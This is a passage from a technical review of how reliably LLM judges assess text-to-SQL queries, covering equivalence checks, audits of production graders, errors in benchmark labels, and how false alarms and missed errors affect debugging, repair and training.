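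The check wrongly accepted none of the 21 inequivalent pairs, but its true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 15%. The design of the check is a better reason to trust it, because two identical texts can hardly mean different things. That reasoning fails if preprocessing removes a real difference. The researchers discuss replacing the selected columns with an asterisk, which stands for "all columns", to focus the comparison on joins and filters. A query for employees' names and a query for their salaries would then be identical. The researchers consider this replacement useful in some business settings but unsuitable for rigorous benchmarks, and they don't specify whether they used it in this test.

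The string check also affects how we should read GPT-4's scores. The 58 scored pairs include 47 equivalent ones. Only 25 of the equivalent pairs in the full set have texts that differ, so at least 22 of the 47 must be pairs that the string check accepts. If the check ran first, as the pipeline specifies, GPT-4 never judged those pairs, and its own record is worse than the published one:

| | Published score | If the string check settled 22 pairs | If it settled all 31 |
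|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs accepted | 42 of 47 (89%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Inequivalent pairs flagged | 9 of 11 (82%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Acceptances that were correct | 42 of 44 (95%) | 20 of 22 (91%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Flags that were correct | 9 of 14 (64%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

On this reading, GPT-4 was no better at recognising equivalent queries than at catching inequivalent ones, and may have leaned slightly towards labelling pairs inequivalent. The high recall on "equivalent" would be due in good part to pairs that a text comparison can identify as equivalent. The counts are too small to establish a bias in either direction.

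### The later perfect score

After revising the pipeline several times and updating the model, the researchers reached 100% precision and recall on the original test data. This is weak evidence that the judge had become reliable, because they had already seen its mistakes on that data. GPT-4 had made only seven errors on the 58 scored pairs. The prompt has room for rules and worked examples, so a team could fix seven known errors one at a time without making the judge better on new queries.

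A perfect score on fresh data would also leave doubt, because a judge that flagged all 21 inequivalent pairs in a new set could still have a true recall as low as 85%. The usual formula for a confidence interval misses this uncertainty. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, its interval shrinks to zero width at a score of 100%. No interval accounts for tuning the judge on the test data. Arawjo finds that this problem is common, since systems for building LLM judges rarely separate the examples used to adjust a judge from those used to validate it.

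Zeng and colleagues made a separate development set and used it for tuning. They sorted failures from their internal tests into 14 categories, such as a missing join or a wrong filter, and kept one pair from each. They then defined equivalence more clearly, added examples with worked reasoning and made the grading criteria more detailed. The tuned pipeline scored 92.9% (13 out of 14) on this set. That one prompt could handle so many kinds of difficult case is encouraging, but the researchers had written it to handle these cases.

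### A second test on synthetic pairs

The researchers also wrote 80 equivalent and 80 inequivalent pairs to test strict equivalence, based on their catalogue of SQL patterns, which includes the DISTINCT and price examples from the start. An initial pipeline, which they describe as already improved, did poorly on the equivalent pairs. Many of its failures involved subqueries (queries nested inside other queries). The model had trouble recognising that a query with a subquery could be equivalent to one that joins two tables.

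They added a module that rewrites subqueries as left joins, which keep every row of the first table, even those with no match in the second. They also changed the prompt to use the Miniature and Mull strategy from *LLM-SQL-Solver*. Both versions of the pipeline used GPT-4o, a newer model. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

| | Initial pipeline | New pipeline |
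|---|---|---|
| Recall on "equivalent" | 49 of 80 (61.25%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Recall on "inequivalent" | 72 of 80 (90%) | 67 of 80 (83.75%) |
| Youden's J | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Precision on "equivalent" | 86% | 85% |
| Precision on "inequivalent" | 70% | 94% |

The initial pipeline's flags were less precise because the judge wrongly rejected 31 of the 80 equivalent pairs. The share of errors can't explain the difference, since the two labels are equally common here. The same pattern of precision can therefore have different causes, even within one study.

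The new pipeline made 27 fewer false alarms than the old one but missed five more errors. It was more lenient, but also much better at distinguishing equivalent from inequivalent pairs. In the signal detection model described earlier, d′, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.6 to 2.6. If only the threshold had changed, a pipeline that accepted 95% of the equivalent pairs, as the new one did, would have caught about 47% of the inequivalent ones instead of 84%.

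The small loss on inequivalent pairs could be chance. Even if exactly five pairs went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a split that one-sided would happen about 6% of the time without any real change. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the rewriting module caused the loss, which is plausible because a rewrite can change what a query means. For example, a query that uses a subquery to find customers who have placed an order lists each customer once. A careless rewrite with a left join would also include customers with no orders and repeat those with several. The new pipeline runs the string check after the rewriting, so if a faulty rewrite made two different queries identical, the pipeline would accept them without sending them to GPT-4o. But the researchers introduced the rewriting and the new prompt together, so the test can't show which of them caused the loss or the gain.

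The gain on equivalent pairs is too large to be due to chance, but it may not carry over fully to new queries because the researchers designed the rewriting module after studying the initial pipeline's failures on these same pairs. The 95% therefore has some of the same weakness as the earlier 100%.

Some of the "equivalent" labels may also be wrong. The catalogue gives two queries for listing the names of departments with at least one employee, and treats them as equivalent. The first selects each department whose number appears in the employee table. The second joins the two tables and groups the rows by department name. If a company has two departments called Sales, each with its own number and staff, the first query returns "Sales" twice and the second returns it once. The two VIP queries differ in the same way. If the 80 equivalent pairs include cases like this one, or like the active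 and inactive employees described earlier, some of the initial pipeline's 31 false alarms were correct under the strict standard. Part of the improvement could then come from accepting queries that differ.

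## Audits of graders and labels in working text-to-SQL systems

Zeng and colleagues scored a judge on a few dozen pairs from a business system. Liu and colleagues used more human labels to audit a judge already used to filter queries in SynCA, a production text-to-SQL pipeline. They traced most of the judge's false alarms to a single mistake.

### The judge at the end of the pipeline

SynCA creates questions about a table of 604,146 telecom customers, along with SQL queries that answer them. One language model writes the questions. Three others each write a query, and a question passes if at least two of the queries return the same rows. Models debate the remaining cases for up to two rounds. A final judge, originally OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, then decides whether each surviving query is faithful to its question. The judge has no reference query, so it assesses faithfulness instead of equivalence.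 Its verdicts affect a tool that about 30 analysts use daily and the data the company uses to train its own models.

The audit began because analysts kept finding sensible queries among those the judge had flagged. Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of them flagged, and settled their disagreements by discussion. An outside annotator, who saw neither their labels nor any model's verdict, agreed with them on 95.7% of the queries.

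The judge's false-alarm rate was 77.1% and its missed-error rate was 14.3%, which gives these counts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly faithful | 44 | 148 | 192 |
| Truly unfaithful | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Total | 50 | 184 | 234 |

The grader flagged 184 queries as unfaithful, and 36 of them (19.6%) were. Of all the queries, 17.9% were unfaithful, so picking queries at random would have found errors almost as often. Of the queries the grader accepted, 88% were faithful, compared with 82% of all queries. Youden's J is 0.09.

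The researchers' main measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two labellers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge and the people agreed on 80 of the 234 queries, or 34.2%. The people called 82% of the queries faithful and the judge accepted 21%, so they would have agreed on 31.6% by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore 0.04.

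### What the sampling did

On a second set of 200 queries, which the researchers describe as a uniform random sample, the same judge reached a kappa of 0.42. Much of the difference probably comes from how they chose the first set.

The second set contained 36 unfaithful queries. If the judge caught 86% of them, as it did on the first set, a kappa of 0.42 means that it flagged about 27% of the faithful queries, not 77%. Suppose a judge with those rates grades 1,000 queries, of which 100 are unfaithful. An auditor then draws 184 of its flags and 50 of its acceptances at random, the same numbers as in the first set:

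| | All 1,000 queries | The auditor's 234 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful queries | 100 | 49 |
| False-alarm rate | 27% | 74% |
| Missed-error rate | 14% | 2% |
| Flags that are right | 26% | 26% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.12 |

A sample drawn mostly from the judge's flags includes many false alarms and leaves out most of the faithful queries that the judge accepted. This nearly triples the measured false-alarm rate for the same judge. The share of flags that are right stays the same because the auditor drew the flags at random. The first set is therefore reasonable evidence that few of this judge's flags were right, but poor evidence that the judge flagged three-quarters of all faithful queries.

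This doesn't account for everything. The real sample had six missed errors among its 50 acceptances, where the example has one. The researchers wanted cases that people might dispute, so the acceptances they picked may have been unusually hard.

The second set doesn't look like a uniform random sample either. A newer judge, Qwen3.6-27B, accepted 140 of the 200 queries, found minor issues in 20 and flagged 40. It flagged 10.4% of the pool of about 1,240 queries outside the first set, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 21 flagged queries and almost never 40. The round numbers suggest that someone chose the sample by Qwen's verdicts. After reweighting the results to match the pool, the researchers estimate that 90.6% of its queries are faithful, which makes errors about half as common there as in the second set.

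### An invented requirement

One column in the customer table holds a grade, usually A, B, C or D. It can also hold E, which means "other", or z, which means "not provided". The judge received the first ten rows of each query's result. When an E, a z or an empty value appeared there, the judge often flagged the query for "including invalid grades", although the question did not exclude any grades. The researchers call this "grade hallucination" and attribute 66% of the 148 false alarms to it.

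That percentage is approximate. A second coder, given the same 148 explanations, put only 68% of the researchers' cases in this category. The second coder was gpt-4o-mini, the judge that had made the mistakes, although the paper describes it as a different model from any judge under audit.

The researchers tried four changes to the prompt. One told the judge to reason step by step. Another added a rubric that defined "unfaithful" and forbade invented requirements. A third removed the preview of the results, and a "strict" version told the judge to flag a query only if it broke a specific condition in the question. All four nearly eliminated the false alarms and greatly increased the missed errors:

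| Prompt | False-alarm rate | Missed-error rate | Youden's J | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 14% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Step by step | 4% | 71% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Rubric | 11% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| No preview | 7% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Strict | 7% | 74% | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Removing the preview from the prompt mostly changed the judge's label bias. The judge raised about 135 fewer false alarms but missed about 19 more errors, going from flagging nearly everything to missing most of the errors.

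J also rose, which suggests that the judge's ability improved somewhat. Under the signal detection model, if the original judge had only raised its threshold until its false-alarm rate fell to 7%, it would have caught about 12% of the errors. Without the preview, the judge caught 40%. The 42 unfaithful queries are too few to rank the four prompts.

The comparison is also biased against the original prompt. Most of the queries were in the set because that prompt had flagged them, often wrongly. Even a prompt that was no better overall would tend to raise fewer false alarms on queries selected for the original prompt's mistakes. J doesn't correct for this, because the selection changed the recalls it is calculated from.

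The preview misled the weak judge but may have helped stronger ones. Removing it lowered kappa from 0.72 to 0.67 for Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.64 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised kappa to 0.79 for both. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Replacing the judge

The researchers tested three possible replacements with the original prompt. Some of the rates below follow from the kappas and other scores they report:

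| Judge | False-alarm rate, first set | Missed-error rate, first set | J, first set | Kappa, first set | Kappa, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 77% | 14% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 5% | 36% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4% | about 30% | about 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2% | 36% | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The stronger judges are much better at telling faithful queries from unfaithful ones. The second set, which the old judge's flags didn't influence, supports this. But on the first set, the stronger judges tend to accept queries and miss about a third of the errors. A team that replaced gpt-4o-mini because of its false alarms would see far fewer of them, but might not notice that the new judge missed twice as many errors.

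Qwen did better on the second set, where it caught all 36 errors and made four false alarms. Counting minor issues as passes, it passed 160 queries, and none of them was unfaithful. But up to about 2% of its passes in the wider pool could be wrong. Because errors make up only about 9% of that pool, its recall there could be as low as about 80%.

To choose between Qwen and Opus, the researchers labelled 96 queries on which the two gave different verdicts. Qwen was right on 57 and Opus on 39, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen now handles routine work because it costs less. Running it on the company's own hardware costs about $0.10 per 1,000 questions, compared with $30 for Opus and $0.40 for the old judge.

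### Combining judges

Pairing gpt-4o-mini with gpt-5.4-mini made the results worse. When the pair flagged a query if either judge did, kappa fell from the stronger judge's 0.63 to 0.07, because the pair's flags included all of the weaker judge's false alarms. When both had to flag it, kappa was 0.57, because the weaker judge missed some queries that the stronger one had correctly flagged. The two judges disagreed on 154 queries, and the stronger one was right on 142 of them. gpt-5.4-mini and Qwen disagreed on only 19, with one right on 12 and the other on 7. The researchers recommend checking how often each judge is right when they disagree before combining them, since the weaker judge adds little if the other is nearly always right.

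Ullah and Serwadda also found that which models are in a group of judges matters more than how many there are. The best single judge had a J just below 0.4 on the pooled queries of six models, and the best pairs and trios that required a unanimous vote to accept a query did slightly better. Groups that included the weaker query writers, such as Gemma 3 27B or Code Llama 34B, were more likely to rank near the bottom. The results also depended on which model wrote the queries. The larger gpt-oss model had a J above 0.8 on Code Llama's queries, but Code Llama had a J of about zero on its own queries.

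The SynCA audit had success with "unanimity routing", in which GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus all grade each query and a person decides whenever they don't all agree. The three judges agreed on 89.7% of the first set, with a kappa of 0.79 on those queries. A majority vote of the same judges on every query reached 0.73. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to leaving out the disputed queries, since each judge's accuracy is unchanged.

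Judges can also be wrong when they all agree. The reported scores imply that about ten of the 210 automatic verdicts were mistakes. Opus made only three false alarms on the whole set, so at least seven of the ten must be incorrect queries that all three judges accepted. No one reviews these queries, because the judges agree on them. Adding gpt-4o-mini as a fourth judge raised kappa to 0.83 but cut the share settled automatically to 29%, leaving most queries for people to review.

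### A judge with no false alarms

An audit at JPMorganChase produced nearly the opposite pattern. Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNLQ*, describe a text-to-SQL system and the GPT-4o judge they used to score it. They compared the judge with people on two parts of the BIRD benchmark:

| | Banking questions | European football questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results accepted | 72 of 72 | 85 of 85 |
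| Incorrect results flagged | 32 of 34 | 42 of 44 |
| Acceptances that were right | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Flags that were right | 100% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Every flag was right, so precision here is higher on "inequivalent" than on "equivalent". About a third of the results were incorrect, but a judge with no false alarms would have perfectly precise flags even if only 5% were. The judge raised no false alarms on 157 correct results, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. It missed four of 78 errors, which is compatible with a true miss rate of 2% to 12%.

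The judge had an easier task than SynCA's. It compared only the result tables from the reference and generated queries, without having to interpret either query, so it had little opportunity to invent a requirement. Its standard was also loose: a result counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, even alongside other values. If the reference returns 42 and the generated query returns 42 and 99, the judge should accept. This allows a harmless extra column, but it could also let through a query that returns extra rows because it is missing a filter.

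The labelling probably also made the judge look more accurate than it was. Reviewers saw the judge's verdicts first and marked only the ones they disagreed with, so any mistake they overlooked counted as agreement. Each set had one reviewer, so there is no second review to show how often this happened. The SynCA audit provides a stronger check because its outside annotator did not see any verdicts.

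The labels also record only whether a result matches the reference, which can be wrong. Bogdanov and colleagues found this in another part of BIRD, which defines a transaction's total price as its amount multiplied by its price. For a question about the average total price at Czech petrol stations, the reference query averages the price alone. Allowing for such mistakes raised their system's accuracy on that part from 65.6% to 71.9%.

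Their corrections need checking as well. One of the system's queries they present as correct joins a customer's transactions to a monthly total and then sums that total, so it counts the month's total once for every transaction. The answer is too high for any customer with more than one transaction.

### Faulty references written by experts

The 106 banking questions in the JPMorganChase test also appear in the SynCA audit. Liu and colleagues gave their four judges BIRD's reference queries for these questions and asked whether each was faithful. At least one judge flagged 65 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed the 65 and found 27 faulty queries, 16 ambiguous questions and 22 false alarms. One faulty query filters on 20 August 1997 when the question asks about 2 September 1998, and another returns the youngest person when the question asks for the oldest. An independent annotator confirmed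 23 of the 27, so 22% to 25% of these expert-written references appear to be wrong.

The percentages in the paper give these counts for each judge:

| Judge | References flagged | Faulty query | Ambiguous question | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 21 | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 49 | 20 | 11 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42 | 23 | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34 | 19 | 7 | 8 |

The judge that had flagged most of SynCA's faithful queries flagged the fewest here and caught only half of the known faults, so its strictness was not fixed. Counting ambiguous questions as errors, along with faulty queries, raises Qwen's precision from 55% to 81%.

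Qwen caught 23 of the 27 known faults, but its true recall is probably lower. The researchers reviewed only the references that at least one judge had flagged, so the 27 don't include any fault that all four judges missed.

An earlier human audit of the same 106 questions reached a similar figure. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues, 2024) found 22 wrong reference queries. It also found problems in 44 of the questions, such as spelling mistakes and vague wording. In all, 52 of the 106 items had a fault in the question, the query or both. After the queries were corrected, the tested system that had scored best on the original references fell into a tie for last, behind GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt.

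In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a wider definition of error that includes ambiguous questions. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples from a smaller official version of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 from the newer Spider 2.0-Snow benchmark. They corrected 100 randomly chosen BIRD examples and retested 16 systems. On average, 16.4 of a system's results changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% correct, and from seventh place to a tie for first.

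The CHESS results show such labels distorting a judge's score on a real benchmark, as derived earlier for label noise. The original references marked 38 of CHESS's 100 queries wrong. In 12 of those cases, the researchers changed only the reference query, and 11 of CHESS's original queries then turned out to be right. A perfect judge would have accepted all 11, so it would seem to miss at least 29% of the errors when scored against the original labels.

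The share may be larger still among the failures of the strongest systems. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, found that over two-thirds of one generator's apparent failures came from flawed benchmark labels. They used judges that need no reference. One method translates the SQL back into a question and compares it with the original. Another has a model invent a small database and the answer it expects, then runs the query. Unlike a judge that works out both results in prose, this method can't be wrong about what the query returns, although the model can still expect the wrong answer. Together, the methods flagged 64% of the generator's errors.

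### Labels from execution

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether running queries on more databases gives better labels, using four text-to-SQL models and 508 questions from a version of Spider. It compared labels from the single database supplied with each schema to labels from a test suite of 24 to 59 further databases. The suite rejected 521 answers that the single database had accepted.

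An AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, examined these disputed answers in two separate passes, and a third settled the disagreements:

| Reason for the dispute | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question doesn't settle the point | 195 | 37% |
| The answer is wrong | 136 | 26% |
| The reference query appears faulty | 107 | 21% |
| The difference needs data that a real database wouldn't contain | 83 | 16% |

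All 521 answers return different results from the reference on some database in the suite, so a judge asked whether the two queries are strictly equivalent would usually be right to flag them. But only about a quarter of those flags would correctly identify a wrong answer. The 83 answers in the last row may be equivalent even under the strict standard, depending on which databases count as valid.

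Some of the faulty references are easy to spot. For a question about the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward, the reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case and finds nothing, because the database capitalizes the names. Another question asks which car saves the most petrol. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference query sorts the figures alphabetically and returns a Citroën, while the model's query converts them to numbers and returns a Mazda.

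Two SQL experts judged some of the references without knowing which ones the AI had flagged as faulty. They found defects in 55% of the flagged questions and 20% of those the AI had examined but not flagged. From these results, the researchers estimate that 17.5% of the 508 references are faulty. The experts share a laboratory with the researchers and knew the hypothesis, which may have influenced their judgments.

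Two other experts then judged 1,028 answers from two of the models without seeing the references or the execution labels. They agreed with each other on whether an answer was wrong in 97.9% of cases, but often disagreed with the test suite:

| | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the suite accepted that experts called wrong | 17.7% | 15.1% |
| Answers the suite rejected that experts called wrong | 36.8% | 36.3% |

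A "wrong" label from the suite was therefore correct only slightly more than a third of the time. The suite also accepted many wrong answers, some of which may have repeated a mistake in the reference. It accepted about 86% of XiYan-32B's answers and 74% of Kwai-32B's. On these figures, it caught only about a quarter of XiYan-32B's wrong answers and just under half of Kwai-32B's. The suite agreed with the experts slightly less often than the single database did.

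These mistakes carry over into any guarantee based on the labels. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* studies systems that decline to answer when they are unsure, using a threshold meant to keep wrong answers to at most 10% of questions. The two models met that limit under the single-database labels used to set the threshold, with wrong answers on 9.9% and 9.8% of questions, but the experts judged the rates to be 20.0% and 17.2%.

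## What uneven reliability means for finding bugs

Zeng and colleagues noticed that their judge did worse on inequivalent pairs, but argued that this matters little because wrong queries are rare. A team using a judge to find bugs relies most on its "inequivalent" verdicts, so whether the argument holds depends on how the rarity of wrong queries affects the reliability of those verdicts.

### The rare-errors argument

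The argument has three steps:

1. In practice, a text-to-SQL system writes far fewer wrong queries than right ones.
2. The judge therefore has little checking to do on inequivalent queries, so its lower scores there do little harm.
3. The judge is therefore "robust enough especially for the debugging purpose".

On the most favourable reading, this means the judge accepts few wrong outputs in absolute terms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. At the recalls Zeng and colleagues report, their judge would miss nine of the 50, less than 1% of all outputs. A team that only wants most of its accepted queries to be right could reasonably be satisfied with that.

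But rarity also lowers the precision of flags, which was already the judge's lowest score:

| Per 1,000 outputs | 5% are wrong | 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 41 | 8 |
| False alarms | 101 | 105 |
| Errors missed | 9 | 2 |
| Flags that are right | 29% | 7% |
| Accepted outputs that are wrong | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The judge is still useful when 5% of outputs are wrong. A person reads 142 flagged outputs instead of 1,000 and finds 41 errors, whereas 142 outputs picked at random would contain about seven. Only about 1% of the accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 5% of all outputs. But 101 of the flagged outputs are correct, and the judge misses 18% of the errors, a share that doesn't shrink as errors become rarer.

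The argument would also justify using a judge that accepts everything. If 1% of outputs contain errors, such a judge would let through only ten errors per 1,000 outputs, but it would find no bugs.

These projections are rough because the recalls were measured on so few pairs. Within the intervals given earlier, the judge might catch from 26 to 48 of the 50 errors and raise from about 50 to 220 false alarms. Reducing false alarms would improve precision more than catching more errors would. If the judge flagged 5% of correct queries instead of 10.6%, 46% of its flags would be right. If it caught every error but still flagged 10.6% of correct queries, only 33% of its flags would be right.

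### How often text-to-SQL systems are wrong

In Zeng and colleagues' own data, 27% of the labelled pairs are inequivalent, which doesn't fit well with the premise that errors are rare. Few teams know the error rate of a live system. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* warns that developers usually stop measuring accuracy once a system is in use, so its quality can decline unnoticed.

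Error rates vary widely across recent tests. In *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026), a system with a carefully prepared description of each database got 32 of 547 questions wrong on Spider2-Snow. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) tests its own system on its own benchmark of 900 business questions. The system got 8.3% wrong, while the best of three competitors got 63% wrong. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o got 20% of questions wrong on simple business databases and 43% on complex ones. In the SynCA pipeline audited by Liu and colleagues, about 9.4% of the queries were unfaithful even after several rounds of filtering.

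If Zeng and colleagues' judge kept the same recalls on all of these, it would perform as follows:

| Queries | Error share | Flags that are right | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic-layer system, Spider2-Snow | 5.9% | 32% | 11 |
| Cost-aware system, business questions | 8.3% | 41% | 15 |
| SynCA, after filtering | 9.4% | 44% | 17 |
| GPT-4o, simple databases | 20% | 66% | 37 |
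| GPT-4o, complex databases | 43% | 85% | 78 |
| Best competitor, business questions | 63% | 93% | 114 |

The argument has problems at both ends of the table, because most flags are false alarms when errors are rare, and many errors go undetected when they are common. The precision figures for the strongest systems are probably also too high, since stronger generators tend to make errors that are harder to catch.

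A low average error rate can also hide a group of questions with many errors. On Spider2-Snow, the semantic-layer system failed eight of the 18 questions written for native Snowflake databases. Those 18 questions make up 3% of the benchmark but account for a quarter of the system's errors. The benchmark's labels also warrant caution, because Jin, Zhu and colleagues found faults in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples they checked.

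### When a flag is worth reading

Whether 29% precision is good enough depends on what reading costs and what an undetected error costs. Let C be the cost of reading one output, V the loss avoided by finding an error, and p the chance that the output is wrong. Reading it is worthwhile when:

p × V > C, or equivalently p > C / V

For a flagged output, p is the precision of flags. The same rule applies to accepted outputs, where p is the share of them that are wrong. At a 5% error share, Zeng and colleagues' judge therefore divides the possibilities into three:

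- If C / V is below 1.1%, every output is worth reading, and the judge can only suggest which to read first.
- If C / V is between 1.1% and 29%, only the flagged outputs are worth reading.
- If C / V is above 29%, even the flagged outputs aren't worth reading.

Suppose reading a query takes five minutes and an undetected error wastes an hour of someone's time. C / V, the ratio of these times, is then 8.3%, and flagged outputs are worth reading if 5% of all outputs are wrong but not if 1% are. If an undetected error wastes two working days instead, C / V is about 0.5%, and every output is worth reading if 5% are wrong, but only the flagged ones if 1% are.

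A trial at Meta shows that a bug-finding tool can be useful despite low precision. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes tests for proposed code changes. It looks for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new, which means the change has altered the program's behaviour, either through a bug or as the engineer intended. The researchers sent 41 of these alerts to engineers, who confirmed eight as bugs, a precision of 19.5%. Four of the eight would have caused serious failures. Engineers reported that dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours.

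The trial covered only code changes that another tool had rated as high-risk, which probably raised both the share of changes with real bugs and the harm from missing one. The cost rule also assumes that people read the hundredth flag as carefully as the first, but they probably don't if most of the earlier flags were false.

### What other uses require

Teams also use verdicts in ways that don't involve a person reading each flag, and each use depends on different rates:

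| Use of the verdicts | What matters most |
|---|---|
| Choosing outputs for people to read | Precision on "inequivalent" for the cost of reading, recall on "inequivalent" for the bugs found |
| Blocking an answer or a release | Recall on "equivalent" if wrongful blocking is costly, recall on "inequivalent" if an error is dangerous |
| Tracking a pass rate | Youden's J, and whether both recalls stay the same |
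| Learning which errors occur | Precision and recall on each type of error |
| Starting an automatic repair | Precision on "inequivalent", and how often the repair breaks a correct query |
| Rewarding a model in training | Youden's J, and whether the judge repeats its mistakes |

If 5% of queries are wrong, blocking every flagged query would withhold 101 correct ones to stop 41 wrong ones. Where rejecting a useful query does more harm than accepting a slightly flawed one, as Zeng and colleagues say can happen in business software, their judge shouldn't block queries on its own. It would also work poorly as a release check. If a release had to get through 20 test queries without a flag, a flawless release would pass only about one time in ten, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent.

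J determines how much of a real change in quality shows up in the pass rate. With a J of 0.71, a ten-point rise in the error share lowers the pass rate by about seven points, and the rate itself is biased. The pass rate can also change when quality doesn't. If the error share stays at 20% but a new generator's errors are harder to spot, so that recall on "inequivalent" drops from 0.82 to 0.60, the pass rate rises by more than four points.

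Automatic repair can turn a false alarm into a real error. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested five basic repair methods on one system's BIRD queries. The method that fixed the most had a language model rewrite each query after seeing its result and the values its columns can hold. It fixed 161 of 690 wrong queries (23%) but broke 8.1% of the correct ones. Suppose a team applied it only to the queries that Zeng and colleagues' judge flags. Per 1,000 outputs, it would fix about ten errors and create about eight if 5% of the outputs were wrong, but fix about two and create about nine if only 1% were.

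DIN-SQL's built-in repair step, which rewrites every query, fixed 61 BIRD queries and broke 113. Shen and colleagues' tool, MapleDoctor, looks for specific symptoms and calls a language model only when no fixed rule settles the repair. On the same queries, it fixed 118 and broke 15. Across all the systems tested, MapleDoctor broke 75 queries, and 72 of those involved the language model, usually acting on a false report of an error.

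Verdicts can also be used to train a model. In one common method, the model writes several answers to a task, a checker passes or fails each, and training makes answers like the passing ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that if the checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, the training signal is proportional to the checker's J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that the model therefore improves if J is above zero, though more slowly when J is small, and gets worse if J is below zero. Its experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero.

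It is less clear whether false alarms or missed errors do more harm in training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test score of 0.896 when the checker rejected 50% of right answers and passed 5% of wrong ones, and 0.878 when it rejected 5% of right answers and passed 50% of wrong ones. Each score came from a single run, and the paper warns against inferring a general preference for one type of error over the other.

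The theory also treats the checker's mistakes as random, whereas real checkers repeat the same mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 Python tasks, once with about three tests per task and once with about 105. A wrong program that passed the three tests passed them every time it appeared. Of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests, about 48% had real bugs, while the rest failed for reasons such as faulty tests. The average harm was small, with the two versions finishing only 0.2 percentage points apart on new tasks, but the wrong rewards were concentrated on particular tasks. An LLM judge that always overlooks an empty field would likewise keep rewarding the same flawed query.

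### Errors that share a cause

Wrong queries also come in groups, and a group is often more useful to a developer than any single query because one fault can cause the whole group. Shen and colleagues sorted 4,602 wrong queries into 27 types. CHESS, one of the systems they studied, made 58 errors on BIRD by comparing unrelated columns, such as the ID of a playing card and the ID of a set of cards. Another system, MAC-SQL, made six such errors. The researchers traced the difference to CHESS removing the columns needed to link tables before they reached the model. CHESS's developers confirmed and fixed the fault.

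CHESS made 765 errors in that test. Suppose a judge caught none of the 58 but 90% of the rest. Its recall on "inequivalent" would be 83%, about the same as that of Zeng and colleagues' judge, but it would never flag the fault. More test queries wouldn't help, because the judge would accept every new example of the same error.

Judges can easily overlook some common kinds of error. *PV-SQL* (2026) sorted the failures of six models on BIRD and attributed 41.3% to misreading the database and 24.8% to misreading the question. GPT-4o did the sorting and was right on 88 of 100 sampled cases. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a query looks for cards with the status "legal", but the database stores "Legal", so the query finds nothing. A judge that can't see the data may dismiss the capital letter as a difference in style.

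Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SQL-BUGs*, asked six models to find faulty queries and name the type of error. The test had 1,019 correct queries and 999 faulty ones. GPT-4o flagged 85% of the faulty queries and accepted 69% of the correct ones, but its success at naming the error varied widely:

| Type of error | Share that GPT-4o named correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong sort direction | 83% |
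| Missing condition stated in the question | 67% |
| Wrong column | 33% |
| DISTINCT missing or not needed | 7% |
| Wrong type of join | 0% |
| Misused window function | 0% |

None of the six models correctly named a single error involving a wrong join type or a window function. A wrong join type can drop students who have taken no courses from a list of all students. A window function calculates a value such as a running total across related rows. GPT-4o may still have flagged some of these queries for another reason, which would be enough to get a person to read them. But a developer who counted errors by the judge's explanations would conclude that the system never chose the wrong join.

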